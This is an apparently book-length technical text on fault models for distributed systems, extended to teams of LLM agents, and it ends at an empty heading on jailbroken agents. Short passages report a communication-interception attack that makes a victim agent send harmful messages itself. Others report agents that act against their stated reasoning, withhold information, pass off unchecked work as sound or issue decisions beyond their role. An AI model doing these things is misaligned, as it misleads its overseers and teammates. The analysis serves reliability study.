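Aghili and colleagues give the waiting time of the Byzantine version. Let d be the longest time a message takes to cross one link, including processing, and e the largest difference between two correct clocks. Let D be the largest number of links that a message may have to cross after f faults, taking the shortest route each time. Processes accept a message after

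f(d + e) + e + D·d

The first term covers the delays that faulty components can cause, and the last covers the time a message takes to cross the rest of the network. Here f includes broken links as well as faulty processes.

With d = 100 milliseconds and e = 10 milliseconds, the four fully connected agents would wait 110 milliseconds if they allowed for no faults, because D is 1. With f = 1, a broken link can force a detour, so D is 2 and the wait rises to 320 milliseconds. With f = 2, the wait is 430 milliseconds. The agents wait this long for every message, even when nothing goes wrong, because no agent can know that every component is working.

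In this family, the widest class takes more work and time to tolerate mainly because of signatures, checks and waiting. Message traffic adds little. With n agents, L links and no faults, one broadcast takes 2L − (n − 1) messages, and changing f alone does not affect this number. Four fully connected agents have six links, so a broadcast takes nine messages, three from the sender and two from each of the others.

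The longer version of *Atomic broadcast* (Cristian, Aghili and colleagues, 1995) proves two lower bounds on termination time, which show that in many cases no protocol could finish sooner. Its protocols tolerate any number of faults as long as the faults don't split the network, which matches the f entry for signed messages in the synchronous column. The method would not work without signatures or known delays.

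### Rounds, messages and signatures

In the worst case, tolerating Byzantine faults takes no more rounds than tolerating crashes. Flooding, which handles crashes, takes f + 1 rounds, and so does the unsigned method of Pease and colleagues, which handles Byzantine faults. The two methods differ in how much the processes have to send.

In the unsigned Byzantine method, each agent passes on reports of who said what about whom, rather than just votes as in flooding, and each round adds another layer. With one fault and four agents, the protocol involves 36 reports, 12 in the first round and 24 in the second. Two faults require seven agents, three rounds and 1,092 reports. Three faults require ten agents, four rounds and 36,090 reports. The number of reports grows exponentially with the number of faults, f, so the original method is practical only for very small systems.

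Later protocols do much better, but Dolev and Reischuk proved in 1985 that there is a limit. According to Barborak and colleagues, these are the limits, ignoring constant factors:

| | Unsigned messages | Signed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | nf | n + f² |
| Signatures | none | nf |

For 100 processes of which 33 may be faulty, nf is 3,300 and n + f² is 1,189. These figures leave out constant factors, which matter in a real system, so they only indicate how the number of messages grows. Barborak and colleagues report that existing protocols match both limits on messages. Signatures can therefore reduce the number of messages, though those messages must carry many signatures in total.

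An argument like Dolev and Reischuk's shows that the f² term does not depend on lying. Suppose a leader must broadcast its vote to twenty agents, with f = 10. All correct agents must record the same vote, and it must be the leader's if the leader is correct. An agent that receives no messages must still record a vote, say "hold".

1. In one run, the leader is correct and votes "deploy". Five other agents are faulty. Each ignores the first five messages that reach it from outside the five, and the five exchange no messages among themselves. The correct agents record "deploy".
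2. Suppose the agents outside the five send them no more than 25 messages in total. Then at least one of the five, P, receives no more than five messages, and it ignores them all.
3. In another run, P is correct. The agents that wrote to P, at most five, are faulty and fail to send those particular messages. The other four faulty agents behave as before. P hears nothing and records "hold". The remaining correct agents notice no difference between the runs, so they record "deploy".

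The second run has at most nine faulty agents, which is within the limit, yet correct agents disagree. A correct protocol must therefore send more than 25 messages in the first run, and in general more than (f/2)².

The faulty agents in this argument only lose messages, so the number of messages required already grows with the square of f under general omission faults. The argument doesn't work for crashes, because in the first run P has to ignore the messages it receives while still sending its own, which a crashed agent can't do. Like the number of processes required, the number of messages rises unevenly from one fault class to the next, and a large part of the increase comes with omission faults, before Byzantine faults.

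These are worst cases, and a system may run for months without a fault. In 1999, Castro and Liskov measured the slowdown in normal operation with a file server that ran on four machines and could tolerate one Byzantine fault. On a standard set of file operations, it took 26% longer than the same server without replication, but only 3% longer than a commercial file server on one machine. The second gap was smaller because the commercial server had to write certain changes to disk before it could answer, while the replicated one relied on the copies on its other machines. Their protocol also saved time in normal operation by replacing digital signatures with faster codes based on shared secret keys. These percentages don't account for the three extra machines that the replicated server needed.

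## Choosing a fault model: assumption coverage and mixed models

A designer chooses a fault model by weighing the resources needed to tolerate each class of fault against the probability that the real system will stay within the model. Powell named this probability *assumption coverage* in 1992.

### How coverage limits reliability

Let X stand for everything a proof assumes, for instance that processes fail only by crashing, that at most f of them fail, and that every message arrives within a known time. Powell writes the probability that the system works as

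Pr(correct service) = Pr(correct service, given X) × Pr(X) + ε

The last term, ε, covers runs in which X is false but the service is still correct. A sound proof makes the first factor 1, so further improvements to the protocol cannot raise it. Pr(X) is the coverage. If it is 0.999, the proof guarantees nothing for one mission in a thousand. Powell therefore treats coverage as an upper bound on dependability, which is right as long as nobody relies on ε.

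Coverage can be low even if each assumption looks safe. Suppose one message in a million is lost or late. The chance that all messages arrive on time is 0.999999 raised to the number of messages, which is about 0.90 for a mission with 100,000 messages. The designer can raise this chance by allowing more time for each message, but then every round takes longer.

Another way to raise coverage is to design a protocol that works if either of two assumptions holds. Its coverage is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both hold. If the assumptions are independent and each holds with probability 0.99, the coverage is 0.9999. Powell's example is a failure detector that works if either delays eventually have a bound or replies arrive in a suitable order.

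A wider fault model never has lower coverage than a narrower one for the same number of processes and the same limit f on faulty processes, because it permits every run that the narrower one permits. The Byzantine model allows any behaviour, so its assumption about behaviour cannot be false, but more than f processes may still fail. Tolerating Byzantine faults also takes more processes, each of which can fail. Powell concludes that a more permissive model does not necessarily make a system more dependable.

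### Two units or four

Powell illustrates this with a ten-hour mission without repairs. Each unit fails independently, once every five years on average. He compares designs that tolerate one fault, which takes two units if failures are always crashes and four if they can be Byzantine. He plots the results as curves, and the figures below are calculated from his parameters.

Five years is 43,800 hours, so the probability that a given unit fails during the mission is

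q = 1 − e^(−10/43,800) ≈ 0.000228

The four-unit design fails if at least two units fail. There are six possible pairs, so the probability is about 6q², or 3.1 in ten million.

The two-unit design can fail in two ways. Let p be the share of failures that are crashes. If either unit fails in some other way, the calculation assumes that the whole system fails, which has a probability of about 2(1 − p)q. Both units may also fail, with probability q². The total is about

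2(1 − p)q + q²

A three-unit design that tolerates two crashes fails with probability of about 3(1 − p)q + q³. The table gives failed missions per ten million.

| Share of failures that are crashes | Two units, one crash tolerated | Three units, two crashes tolerated | Four units, one Byzantine fault tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 457 | 685 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 46 | 68 | 3.1 |
| 99.9% | 5.1 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
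| 99.99% | 0.98 | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 0.52 | 0.0001 | 3.1 |

The two-unit and four-unit designs are equally reliable when 1 − p = 2.5q, which puts p near 0.9994. At that point, about one failure in 1,750 is not a crash.

If crashes make up a larger share than that, the two-unit design is more reliable and uses half the hardware. The four-unit design tolerates any single failure, but it has six pairs of units that can fail together, while the two-unit design has only one. If crashes make up a smaller share, the four-unit design is better, because the two-unit design is more likely to have a failure it cannot handle than to lose both units.

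The two-unit design can lose much more reliability than it can gain. Even if every failure is a crash, it is only six times as reliable as the four-unit design. If 99% are crashes, it is about 15 times less reliable, and below 50% it is worse than a single unit with no backup. Adding a third crash-tolerant unit also reduces reliability in the first three rows of the table, because it is one more component that might send a wrong value.

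A designer would need a lot of evidence to be sure of being on the right side of the crossing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one failure in 1,750 is something other than a crash, the designer would have to observe about 5,250 failures, all of them crashes. If each unit fails once every five years, that would take about 26,000 unit-years of operation.

The crossing point also depends on the length of the mission. For a mission of 1,000 hours, q is about 0.023, and the two designs are equally reliable when about 94.4% of failures are crashes. Multiple failures are much more common on a mission this long, so having fewer units is a bigger advantage.

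### Separate limits for separate faults

The comparison treats a system as built either for crashes alone or for Byzantine faults alone. In *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault*, Lincoln and Rushby (1993) point out that in a system built for Byzantine faults alone, under the usual bound of 3f + 1, five or six units tolerate no more faults than four, and the additional units only make a fault more likely. Yet six units can survive more than one failure if most of the failures are simple.

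A *hybrid fault model* has a separate limit for each class of fault. Thambidurai and Park proposed one in 1988 with three classes:

- **Benign:** every correct recipient can tell that the message is missing or invalid.
- **Symmetric:** every correct recipient gets the same wrong value.
- **Asymmetric:** different recipients may get different values.

If there are at most b benign, s symmetric and a asymmetric faults, and the processes relay messages for m rounds after the first, then agreement on one sender's value requires

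n > 2a + 2s + b + m, with m ≥ a

With the fewest rounds, m = a, so each asymmetric fault adds three to the required number of processes, each symmetric fault adds two and each benign fault adds one. Six processes with one round of relaying can tolerate one asymmetric fault and two benign ones, because 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which is less than six. They can instead tolerate one asymmetric and one symmetric fault, or two symmetric ones. With the same number of processes and rounds, the classical algorithm guarantees agreement for only one fault, whatever its kind.

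The benign class excludes some crashes. If a process crashes halfway through a broadcast, its message reaches only some recipients, so Lincoln and Rushby have to count the fault as asymmetric. In *Consensus with Oral/Written Messages*, Schmid and Weiss give omission faults their own limit, so that each requires two additional processes instead of three.

They also allow each process to lose a limited number of messages in every round without counting that process or the sender as faulty. If each link fails independently with probability p and np < 1, adding processes to tolerate such losses raises the coverage, because a violation of the model becomes ever less likely.

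Distinguishing between faults makes a protocol harder to get right. Lincoln and Rushby found that Thambidurai and Park's algorithm was wrong, although it came with a proof. Suppose there are five agents, A to E. A has a benign fault and sends nothing, and E is Byzantine. B, C and D each record "error" for A's vote and report this to the others. The algorithm discards "error" reports before it counts the votes. This leaves only the reports from E, which tells B "deploy" and C "hold". B and C therefore accept different votes for A, and adding more correct agents would not help.

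The algorithm does not distinguish an agent that sends an invalid message from a correct agent that reports one. Lincoln and Rushby fixed this by labelling the correct agent's report "I report an error", adding another such label each time an agent relays it, and keeping these reports in the vote. They had earlier devised other repairs and written convincing proofs for them, but these were also wrong. They found the errors when they tried to check the proofs by computer. The fault model's coverage figure does not include the risk that the algorithm is wrong, because Powell's formula puts that risk in the other factor.

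*A continuum of failure models for distributed computing* (Garay and Perry, 1992) uses only two limits, one on the number of faulty processes and a smaller one on the number of those that are Byzantine. Garay and Perry justify this from experience, in which the overwhelming majority of failures are crashes and worse ones are occasional. Setting the second limit to zero gives the crash model, and setting it equal to the first gives the Byzantine model.

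Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues (2009), in *UpRight Cluster Services*, built a working system on similar lines. They call a failure an *omission* if a machine fails to send required messages but sends nothing incorrect, and a *commission* otherwise. Their system tolerates u failures in total, of which at most r are commissions, and needs

n = 2u + r + 1

machines to put requests in order. The formula follows from the overlap argument for replicas. At least one of the n − 2u machines that two groups share must be free of commission failures, which requires n − 2u ≥ r + 1.

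With u = 2 and r = 1, the system needs six machines, compared with five to tolerate two crashes and seven to tolerate two Byzantine faults. The sixth machine protects against one corrupted server. Only four of the six need to run the application, and the other two only help order requests.

If more than u machines crash, the service stops but gives no wrong answers, whereas it may give wrong answers if more than r machines send incorrect messages. A designer can therefore set u and r separately, according to how much harm an interruption or a wrong answer would do.

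Clement and colleagues added this protection to two widely used programs. In Zookeeper, which coordinates the machines in a cluster, throughput fell by 31% on a workload of mostly reads. In the Hadoop file system, reading slowed by 4% and writing by 30%.

### Building components that fail in simpler ways

A designer can also keep a narrow fault model and raise its coverage by changing the components. Schneider's fail-stop processor does this but requires considerable resources, and engineers have other methods that require fewer.

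In a *self-checking pair*, two processors do the same computation and compare their results. If the results differ, the pair switches itself off, so other components see a crash instead of a wrong value. The pair fails to stop after an error only if both processors produce the same wrong result or the comparison fails.

Two such pairs contain four processors, as many as the Byzantine design in Powell's example. Because a pair stops when either of its processors fails, the probability that both pairs stop is about (2q)², or 2.1 in ten million. That is slightly better than the Byzantine design's 3.1 in ten million, but only if the comparison misses almost no failures. With Powell's parameters, the advantage disappears if it misses about one failure in 8,800. The designer no longer has to assume that processors only crash, but has to make an equally demanding assumption about how reliably the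 checks detect failures.

An outside component can do the checking instead. A slightly mistimed message could split the system in the TTP/C network. In *Modular Formal Analysis of the Central Guardian in the Time-Triggered Architecture*, Pfeifer and von Henke call the fault hypothesis the network relies on rather optimistic. They analyse a *central guardian*, an independent device that uses fixed knowledge about the system, such as the transmission schedule, to convert arbitrary node failures into failures the protocol can handle.

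Signatures narrow a Byzantine fault to an authenticated one. Tamper-resistant hardware can narrow it further by constraining a hostile owner. In the smart-card exchange that Delporte-Gallet and colleagues study, a cheating owner can cause only omissions and crashes, so the protocol can tolerate one hostile owner among three if it has a suitable failure detector. If the owners' computers ran the protocol themselves, tolerating one hostile owner would require four owners, even in a partially synchronous system.

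The narrower assumption can apply to just part of a computer. Powell describes MAFTIA, a project on Internet security. Its host computers could behave arbitrarily but had to authenticate their messages, and each contained a small tamper-proof component that could fail only by crashing. These components communicated over a reserved channel with known delays, while ordinary traffic crossed an asynchronous network. MAFTIA thus mixed timing assumptions as well as fault classes, and it made the strong assumptions only about components small enough to protect.

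All these methods depend on the barrier holding. If an attacker learns how to open one smart card, every card of the same design may be vulnerable, and the number of Byzantine processes could go from zero to n at once.

### GUARDS

GUARDS, the computer architecture that let users choose its redundancy, shows how these decisions fit together in one system. Powell, Arlat and colleagues designed it for three industries with different needs (*GUARDS*). Railway standards required fewer than one catastrophic failure from physical faults in 10¹¹ hours. Nuclear submarines needed redundant parts several metres apart so that one accident could not damage them all. Spacecraft computers might have to survive several faults during phases such as docking, but could switch off spare units to save power during quieter phases.

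To tolerate one fault, the system needed four channels in general, three if their messages carried keyed checksums, or two if each channel checked itself. If safety mattered more than continued operation, the two-channel version could also be used to catch errors by comparing the channels' outputs. With four channels, operators could take one off-line for testing while the other three continued to outvote a fault.

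The checksums are an example of how an assumption about the causes of faults can make a design faster. A sender attaches a separate checksum for each recipient, calculated from the message and a key that only the two of them know. Powell and colleagues chose these checksums over cryptographic signatures because they were faster and the fault model included only accidents, not attacks.

A single Byzantine clock could also defeat the three-channel version, because its clock synchronisation used unsigned values and needed more than 3f channels. The designers of SIFT had met the same problem. Powell and colleagues kept the method because it was simple and fast, and argued that such a clock fault was very improbable. Each channel broadcast the same signal to all the others, and recipients checked that a synchronisation message had the right format and arrived within a narrow time window. Powell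 and colleagues added that anyone using three channels would have to evaluate the probability carefully, so the claim that three channels are enough depends on an estimate of coverage.

### What a single limit hides

Most of the calculations above assume that units fail independently and are equally likely to fail. Keidar and Marzullo list these among four assumptions hidden in the usual limit of f faulty units out of n. The other two concern the type of failure and the length of a run.

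Hybrid models address only the objection about types of failure. They still normally assume that all processes are equally likely to crash and that crashes are independent.

Models that calculate probabilities over time, as Powell's does, can account for the length of a run. This matters because a protocol that runs for more rounds may tolerate more faults, but more faults can also occur while it runs. One pitfall of such models is that analysts often treat several steps as one to keep the calculation manageable. Keidar and Marzullo cite studies that modeled a change of membership in a voting system as instantaneous, although it takes several messages and a failure partway through can block the system.

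Measurements can replace the assumption that all components are equally reliable. Keidar and Marzullo found that some pairs of machines on the Internet were ten times as likely to lose a message as others. One of their sites, in Taiwan, had poor connections to all the other sites, and its connection to Cornell was the least bad. When they routed its traffic through Cornell, performance improved significantly.

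The assumption that units fail independently is the hardest to replace and the most damaging when false. Suppose that in one mission in a million, a single cause disables two or more of the units in Powell's example. The four-unit design's failure rate rises from 3.1 to about 13 per ten million missions. For a seven-unit design that tolerates two Byzantine faults, the rate would be only 0.004 if failures were independent, but about 10 if the common cause disables at least three units. This removes nearly all the benefit of the extra units, and adding more would not restore it.

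Engineers respond partly by removing common causes. GUARDS could place its channels far apart, and its designers considered using different operating systems. They also let the channels run slightly out of step, so that a bug that depends on exact conditions might not affect all of them at once. Only different designs can tolerate a bug that a particular sequence of inputs always triggers. Powell and colleagues lacked the resources to develop different versions of the application software, but they included correlated faults in their reliability models.

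Clement and colleagues dealt with another common cause, power cuts. Several earlier Byzantine protocols kept essential records only in memory, assuming that at most f machines would lose power together. Their UpRight system writes these records to disk, so it stays consistent even if every machine crashes and loses its memory.

Designers can also represent dependent failures in the fault model. An *adversary structure* replaces the number f with a list of the sets of processes that might fail in the same run. *Distributed Protocols Robust Against Malicious Attacks* (Penso, 2008) shows how to run protocols designed for a fixed f under an adversary structure, using fewer processes than the original protocols require.

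Suppose that among five agents, A and B use the same AI model and may both become Byzantine, while C, D and E can each fail only when no other agent does. The list of sets that may fail is {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E}. A single limit on the number of faulty agents would have to be f = 2, which requires seven agents. With the list, five are enough. An agent can act once it has heard from everyone outside one of the sets. Two agents may leave out different sets, and the agents that both heard from must not all belong to a third set. This requires that no three sets on the list together contain every agent, and here any three leave out at least one.

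Such a list is only as accurate as the designer's knowledge of which processes can fail together. It can also be hard to use. Keidar and Marzullo found simple descriptions for some kinds of correlated crashes, but many others led to problems that no known algorithm solves efficiently. If a single cause can corrupt every process, the list includes the whole group, so no protocol can satisfy the condition. Clement and colleagues accept this limit, saying there may be no feasible way to tolerate software bugs that would let an intruder control all the replicas.

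## Jammed agents and buggy agents

The classical fault models come from research on processors and servers. Most AI agents run on a *large language model* (LLM), a program that generates text, including commands to other software, in response to a written prompt. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, argue that a team of such agents has the same basic structure as a distributed system. Each agent works from local information, several work at once, they coordinate by sending messages, and any can fail. They also note that classical models often assume well-defined failures, whereas those of an LLM can be "semantic and probabilistic".

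The same outward failure can have very different causes in these teams. *LumiMAS* (2025), for example, links "task derailment", in which an agent drifts from its goal, to both hallucination and several kinds of attack. A designer therefore still has to classify an agent by what its neighbours observe.

### Jammed agents

Radio interference may jam a drone's signal, a flood of requests may fill an agent's inbox, or the company that runs the model may refuse requests above a certain rate. In each case, the agent's neighbours observe omission or timing faults. None of these problems alters the agent's program, so the neighbours can trust the messages that get through as much as those from a correct agent.

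A system needs uniform agreement if a jammed agent can still act. Suppose A, B and C vote "deploy" and D votes "hold", and interference blocks everything A sends but nothing it receives. B, C and D count A's missing vote as "hold", reach a tie and hold the change back. A knows its own vote, so it counts three to one and deploys the change, although the three correct agents agreed to hold it back.

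Slowness is common in LLM teams. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents coding projects with 20 subtasks each. When a coordinator assigned the subtasks in advance, the slowest agent in a round typically finished 2.64 seconds after the average one. When agents picked their own subtasks, the gap was 1.42 seconds, because fast agents could take over work from slow ones. A delay like this is a timing fault only if the protocol sets a deadline that the agent misses.

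Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, describe a denial of service without an attacker. They ran 100 agents in parallel through a *gateway*, software that passes agents' requests to the companies that run the models. The provider in the test was simulated and could return brief errors. When an error occurred, all 100 agents received it at once, waited for the same fixed interval and retried together. Each wave of retries exceeded the provider's rate limit, so the provider rejected most of them and the agents retried together again. A momentary error thus caused 25% of requests to fail permanently. The remedy is for each agent to wait a random and increasing time before it retries, and for the gateway to stop forwarding requests while the provider is having trouble.

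These are omission and timing faults, but a limit of f faulty agents describes them poorly because a single cause affected all 100 agents. A protocol that tolerates 49 omission faults among 100 agents would have guaranteed nothing. The heard-of model fits this case better because it allows for temporary losses that can affect any agent.

In another of Pandey and Singh's cases, temporary errors added up to a permanent one. A gateway counted requests in progress to enforce a limit, but failed to subtract some that ended in an error. The count rose until the gateway rejected every new request from the affected customer, although none was in progress. For that customer the gateway had in effect crashed, except that it returned an error code with each rejection, so callers could tell that something was wrong.

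Attackers can cause pure timing faults too. *OTora* (2026) studies attacks that make an agent reason far longer than necessary while its answers stay correct.

### Jammers that choose or forge

A jammer that chooses which messages to block stays within the omission model, because the model already lets an adversary decide which messages disappear. It can still influence the result without sending any messages. In the example above, jamming D would have achieved nothing, since the group counts a missing vote as "hold" anyway. But jamming A, B or C makes the other three agents hold the change back, although the blocked agent may still deploy it. Lamport and colleagues accept the same kind of influence from a traitor when a vote is close.

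A jammer that keeps changing its target is harder to tolerate. If it blocks a different agent in each round, all four soon count as faulty. Santoro and Widmayer's result on transient losses applies here, so it can do as much damage as unbounded delays. Hutle and Schiper's two-thirds algorithm would still prevent the agents from reaching different decisions, but the jammer may be able to postpone the decision forever.

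If the jammer can also forge messages, B may receive a "hold" and C a "deploy" that both appear to come from A. A then appears to its neighbours to have equivocated, although it is a correct process. Signatures restore the milder model as long as the jammer can't get A's key, because B and C discard the forgeries and the jammer can only delete, delay or repeat genuine messages.

Signatures do not help if the interceptor can influence what A writes. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that intercepts a victim's incoming messages and gives the victim instructions based on them. The victim then writes and sends the harmful messages itself. If A were the victim, its signature on those messages would be genuine, so the designer has to count A as Byzantine.

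### Acting on old information

If agent A misses the announcement of a new version, it may accurately report a test of the old one. If the report names the version, agent B can ignore it, and the fault remains an omission. If it doesn't, B assumes the report describes the current version, and the fault becomes a wrong value. A followed its protocol in both cases. A designer can therefore keep this fault in the milder omission class by requiring every report to name the information it is based on.

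Agents can also work from outdated information when no message has been lost. In the teams that picked their own subtasks, Mieczkowski and colleagues saw agents edit the same file at the same time, overwrite another agent's earlier work and start on a function before the parts it depended on existed. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams in which a coordinator assigned the subtasks. It would be odd to call any one of these agents faulty, because they had no protocol for taking turns and so could not depart from one.

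### Buggy agents

A buggy agent communicates normally but sends wrong content. It may *hallucinate* (state something plausible that has no basis), lose part of its *context* (the text the model works from), or misread an instruction. If all its neighbours receive the same wrong content, the agent has a value fault.

These faults are hard to spot because the content looks normal. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating agent teams, finds that wrong runs often finish without a hard error signal. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, writes that other agents then build on the invented information. Time-outs and format checks do not catch such errors. Catching them requires comparing the answer with other answers or with the facts.

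The defect may also lie in the software around the model. Pandey and Singh tested a program that kept the histories of many conversations in one shared store. With five conversations at a time, it preserved continuity almost perfectly. With 100, requests overwrote one another's entries, the model received fragments of other conversations, and the continuity rate fell to about 28%. Every response still returned a success code. The model made no error in handling the text it received, but a neighbour would still have observed a value fault.

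Not every bug produces a wrong value. Vinay describes agents that repeat steps indefinitely. Their neighbours eventually detect a time-out, which makes this a timing or omission fault.

### One question, two answers

An LLM usually produces text by *sampling*. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, draws one at random, and repeats. It can therefore give two different answers to the same question.

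Suppose B and C each ask A whether the change is safe. A's software passes each question to the model separately, and B gets "deploy" while C gets "hold". If the protocol requires A to give everyone the same verdict, A has equivocated, even though nobody intended to deceive and A may have no record of the discrepancy.

How often this happens depends on how evenly the model's probability is split. If it answers "deploy" with probability q, independently each time, two answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% for q = 0.9. If B, C and D all ask, there is a 27% chance that they don't all get the same answer. Vinay cites research in which repeated runs of multi-step reasoning tasks diverged by more than 20 to 30%, and notes that small changes in wording can also alter the answer. B and C would probably word their questions differently.

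The fix takes fewer resources than a Byzantine protocol. A's software queries the model once, stores the answer and sends the same text to everyone, so all recipients get the same verdict even if it is wrong. The stored answer has to survive a restart, for the same reason that an agent should record its vote before sending it. Ordinary code, not the model, should do the storing and sending, because a model that rewrites its verdict for each recipient could change the meaning again.

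Even identical text can have different effects. If A sends "ready once the tests pass" to everyone, B may read it as approval and C as a reason to wait. Mieczkowski and colleagues mention such ambiguity as one way LLM teams differ from systems with formal protocols. The message resembles the marginal voltage that Driscoll calls "½", which some receivers read as 0 and others as 1. Restricting votes to a fixed list, such as "deploy" and "hold", removes the ambiguity from votes but not from the discussion before them.

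### A wrong answer is not a crash

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes making LLM systems reliable by voting. The system splits a task into small steps and gives each step to five agents, which can run on different models. A central program groups the answers by meaning. If the largest group contains at least 60% of the answers, an LLM picks the best one from that group. Otherwise the program asks more agents, up to 13 in total.

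Patel and colleagues write that tolerating Byzantine faults would require 3f + 1 agents, but that their system needs only 2f + 1 because they treat model errors as crash faults. They justify this by calling the errors "incorrect but not adversarial".

An agent that crashes, however, sends nothing. Suppose a server asks three agents for a test result. If two of them crash, the server can use the third agent's result, because an agent that can only crash never sends a wrong one. But if two return the same wrong result, they outvote the one that is right. Protocols that tolerate f crashes often need 2f + 1 processes, but only so that any two majorities share a member. They don't check whether an answer is right. Raft, a widely used protocol that Patel and colleagues cite, would copy its leader's wrong answer to every other process.

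The count of 2f + 1 is still defensible, but for a different reason. A wrong answer is a value fault, and 2f + 1 agents can mask f such faults if a trusted process counts the votes, as the central program does here. The same count would work even if the f faulty agents were malicious, provided that the central program is trustworthy and at most f agents are wrong about the same step.

Trusting the voter is a large assumption because the program relies on one model to judge which answers mean the same thing and on another to choose the final answer. Either could make a mistake that adding more agents would not correct. The component that splits up the task could also misread it, and all the agents would then answer the wrong question.

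Whether at most f agents are wrong depends on how often their errors coincide. If each agent errs 5% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five agents is wrong in about 1,160 cases per million, and a majority of 13 in about one. Patel and colleagues report that their system achieved 3.4 errors per million. But they also derive a bound for errors that sometimes coincide:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p

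Here p is the error rate of one agent, P is the error rate of the vote if errors are independent, and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. They put ρ at about 0.08 for models from different families. The last term is then 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, however many agents vote. The true rate could be lower than this bound, but the theorem does not support a figure of 3.4 per million.

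They nevertheless conclude that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation (ρ) of about 0.99. But their formula gives the smallest permissible value of 1 − ρ, the share of cases in which errors are independent. By their bound, a system of 13 agents would need a correlation below about 0.00005 to guarantee at most 3.4 errors per million.

Calling in more agents does not solve this problem either, because three identical wrong answers out of five already reach the 60% threshold and the program accepts them at once. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error all the agents share.

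### Sorting recorded failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and Pan (2025) sort the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of LLM teams into 14 modes. Their taxonomy, MAST, does not use the classical fault classes, so the last column of this table is a matter of judgement.

| Mode | Share of failures | Closest classical class |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | value |
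| Disobeys its role | 1.5% | value |
| Repeats steps | 15.7% | timing (late) |
| Loses conversation history | 2.8% | restart with memory loss |
| Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | timing (late) |
| Resets the conversation | 2.2% | restart with memory loss |
| Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | send omission |
| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | value |
| Withholds information | 0.85% | send omission |
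| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | receive omission |
| Acts differently from its reasoning | 13.2% | value |
| Ends the task too soon | 6.2% | timing (early) |
| Checks the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2% | omission |
| Checks the result wrongly | 9.1% | value |

On this reading, about 43% of the failures are value faults, 34% timing faults, 18% omissions and 5% restarts with memory loss. If a skipped check counts as a value fault, on the grounds that the agent passed off unchecked work as sound, value faults become a majority, at 51%.

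How several entries are classified depends on what the protocol requires. Failing to ask for clarification is an omission only if the protocol required the agent to ask. Otherwise, its neighbours notice only the wrong answer that follows. An agent that disobeys its role may also issue decisions that belong to another agent. The Byzantine model normally rules this out by assuming that recipients know who sent each message, but that doesn't help if they accept decisions the sender had no authority to make.

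The percentages are a rough guide at best. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) finds that 63% of the failure episodes it collected from GitHub belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. The labels are also uncertain. *MASIF* (2026) used an AI judge to find failures in 1,828 runs, and human auditors who rechecked 45 of those runs found 21 failures the judge had missed.

Pandey and Singh sort failures by where they arise and whether ordinary monitoring detects them. A *loud* failure produces an error code, a crash or a similar signal, while a *silent* one returns a success code with corrupted content. Three of their five cases are loud and amount to omission or timing faults: the synchronised retries, the stuck request counter, and a health check that blocked all other work while it ran. The other two, the mixed-up conversations and a bug that merged two commands into one unusable string,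 are silent and lead to value faults.

The distinction resembles Thambidurai and Park's division between benign faults, which every correct recipient can recognise, and all other faults. The two differ because monitoring software may raise an alarm that the other agents never see. The match between silent failures and value faults may also be a coincidence, since there are only five cases, two of them from Pandey and Singh's own tests. Pandey and Singh found no report of faulty model behaviour with a cause clear enough to include, so that row of their table is empty. Hallucinations are common but hard to trace to a specific defect.

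He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, come closest to a fault model in the classical sense. They propose a system in which agents share a log of evidence and keep their own conclusions compatible, without having to use the same words. They list seven faults:

- **Crash:** an agent stops, as in the classical model.
- **Stale evidence:** an agent reads an outdated part of the log, which to the algorithm looks like a receive omission or a delay.
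- **Hallucinated premise:** an agent asserts something that no evidence supports, which is a value fault.
- **Poisoned belief:** an agent stores a wrong or unchecked conclusion and passes it on. Agents that relay it in good faith spread the wrong value, so one fault can come to look like many.
- **Model divergence:** agents reason differently from the same evidence. This need not be a fault if their decisions are compatible.
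- **Verifier error:** a checking program approves an unsafe action or rejects a safe one, which is a value fault in the checker.
- **Rollback-triggering fault:** an action fails in the outside world, and the agents must withdraw the beliefs that led to it. No agent need be faulty.

The list does not include equivocation. He and Yu trust the log, the voting mechanism, the safety rules and the record of which evidence supports which belief. They use a standard protocol such as Raft, which tolerates only crashes, to keep the log consistent. The design is therefore a hybrid that makes stronger assumptions about the conventional software than about the models.

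### What doesn't fit

Some recorded failures are failures of the group rather than of any one agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which a correct minority view disappeared when the agents criticised one another's work. Each agent may have followed its prompt exactly by taking its colleagues' criticism into account. The agents reached agreement, and no limit on the number of faulty processes would have prevented the error.

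Other failures depend on a shared component. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that lost history, conversation resets and repeated steps, as MAST defines them, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. These three account for about 21% of the failures in the table. In classical terms, the faulty process in these cases may be the program that runs the conversation, not any of the agents.

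Correct behavior is harder to define for an AI agent than for a conventional process. A conventional protocol determines what a process must send, given its state and the messages it has received, but the prompt "review this change carefully" does not. Two agents may write quite different reviews that are both acceptable, and people may disagree about whether a third one is. To apply a fault model, a designer first has to replace the prompt with a requirement that others can check, such as reporting whether a named test passed.

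Even then, a correct process must follow its protocol throughout the run. An agent that answers each question correctly 95% of the time has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of answering 100 questions without an error. By the classical definition, almost every such agent is faulty in almost every long run, so the usual guarantees rarely apply to those runs. The limit f makes sense for these agents only if it applies to each question separately, so that an agent that misjudged one change can still count as correct on the next.

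## Jailbroken agents and deliberately misaligned agents

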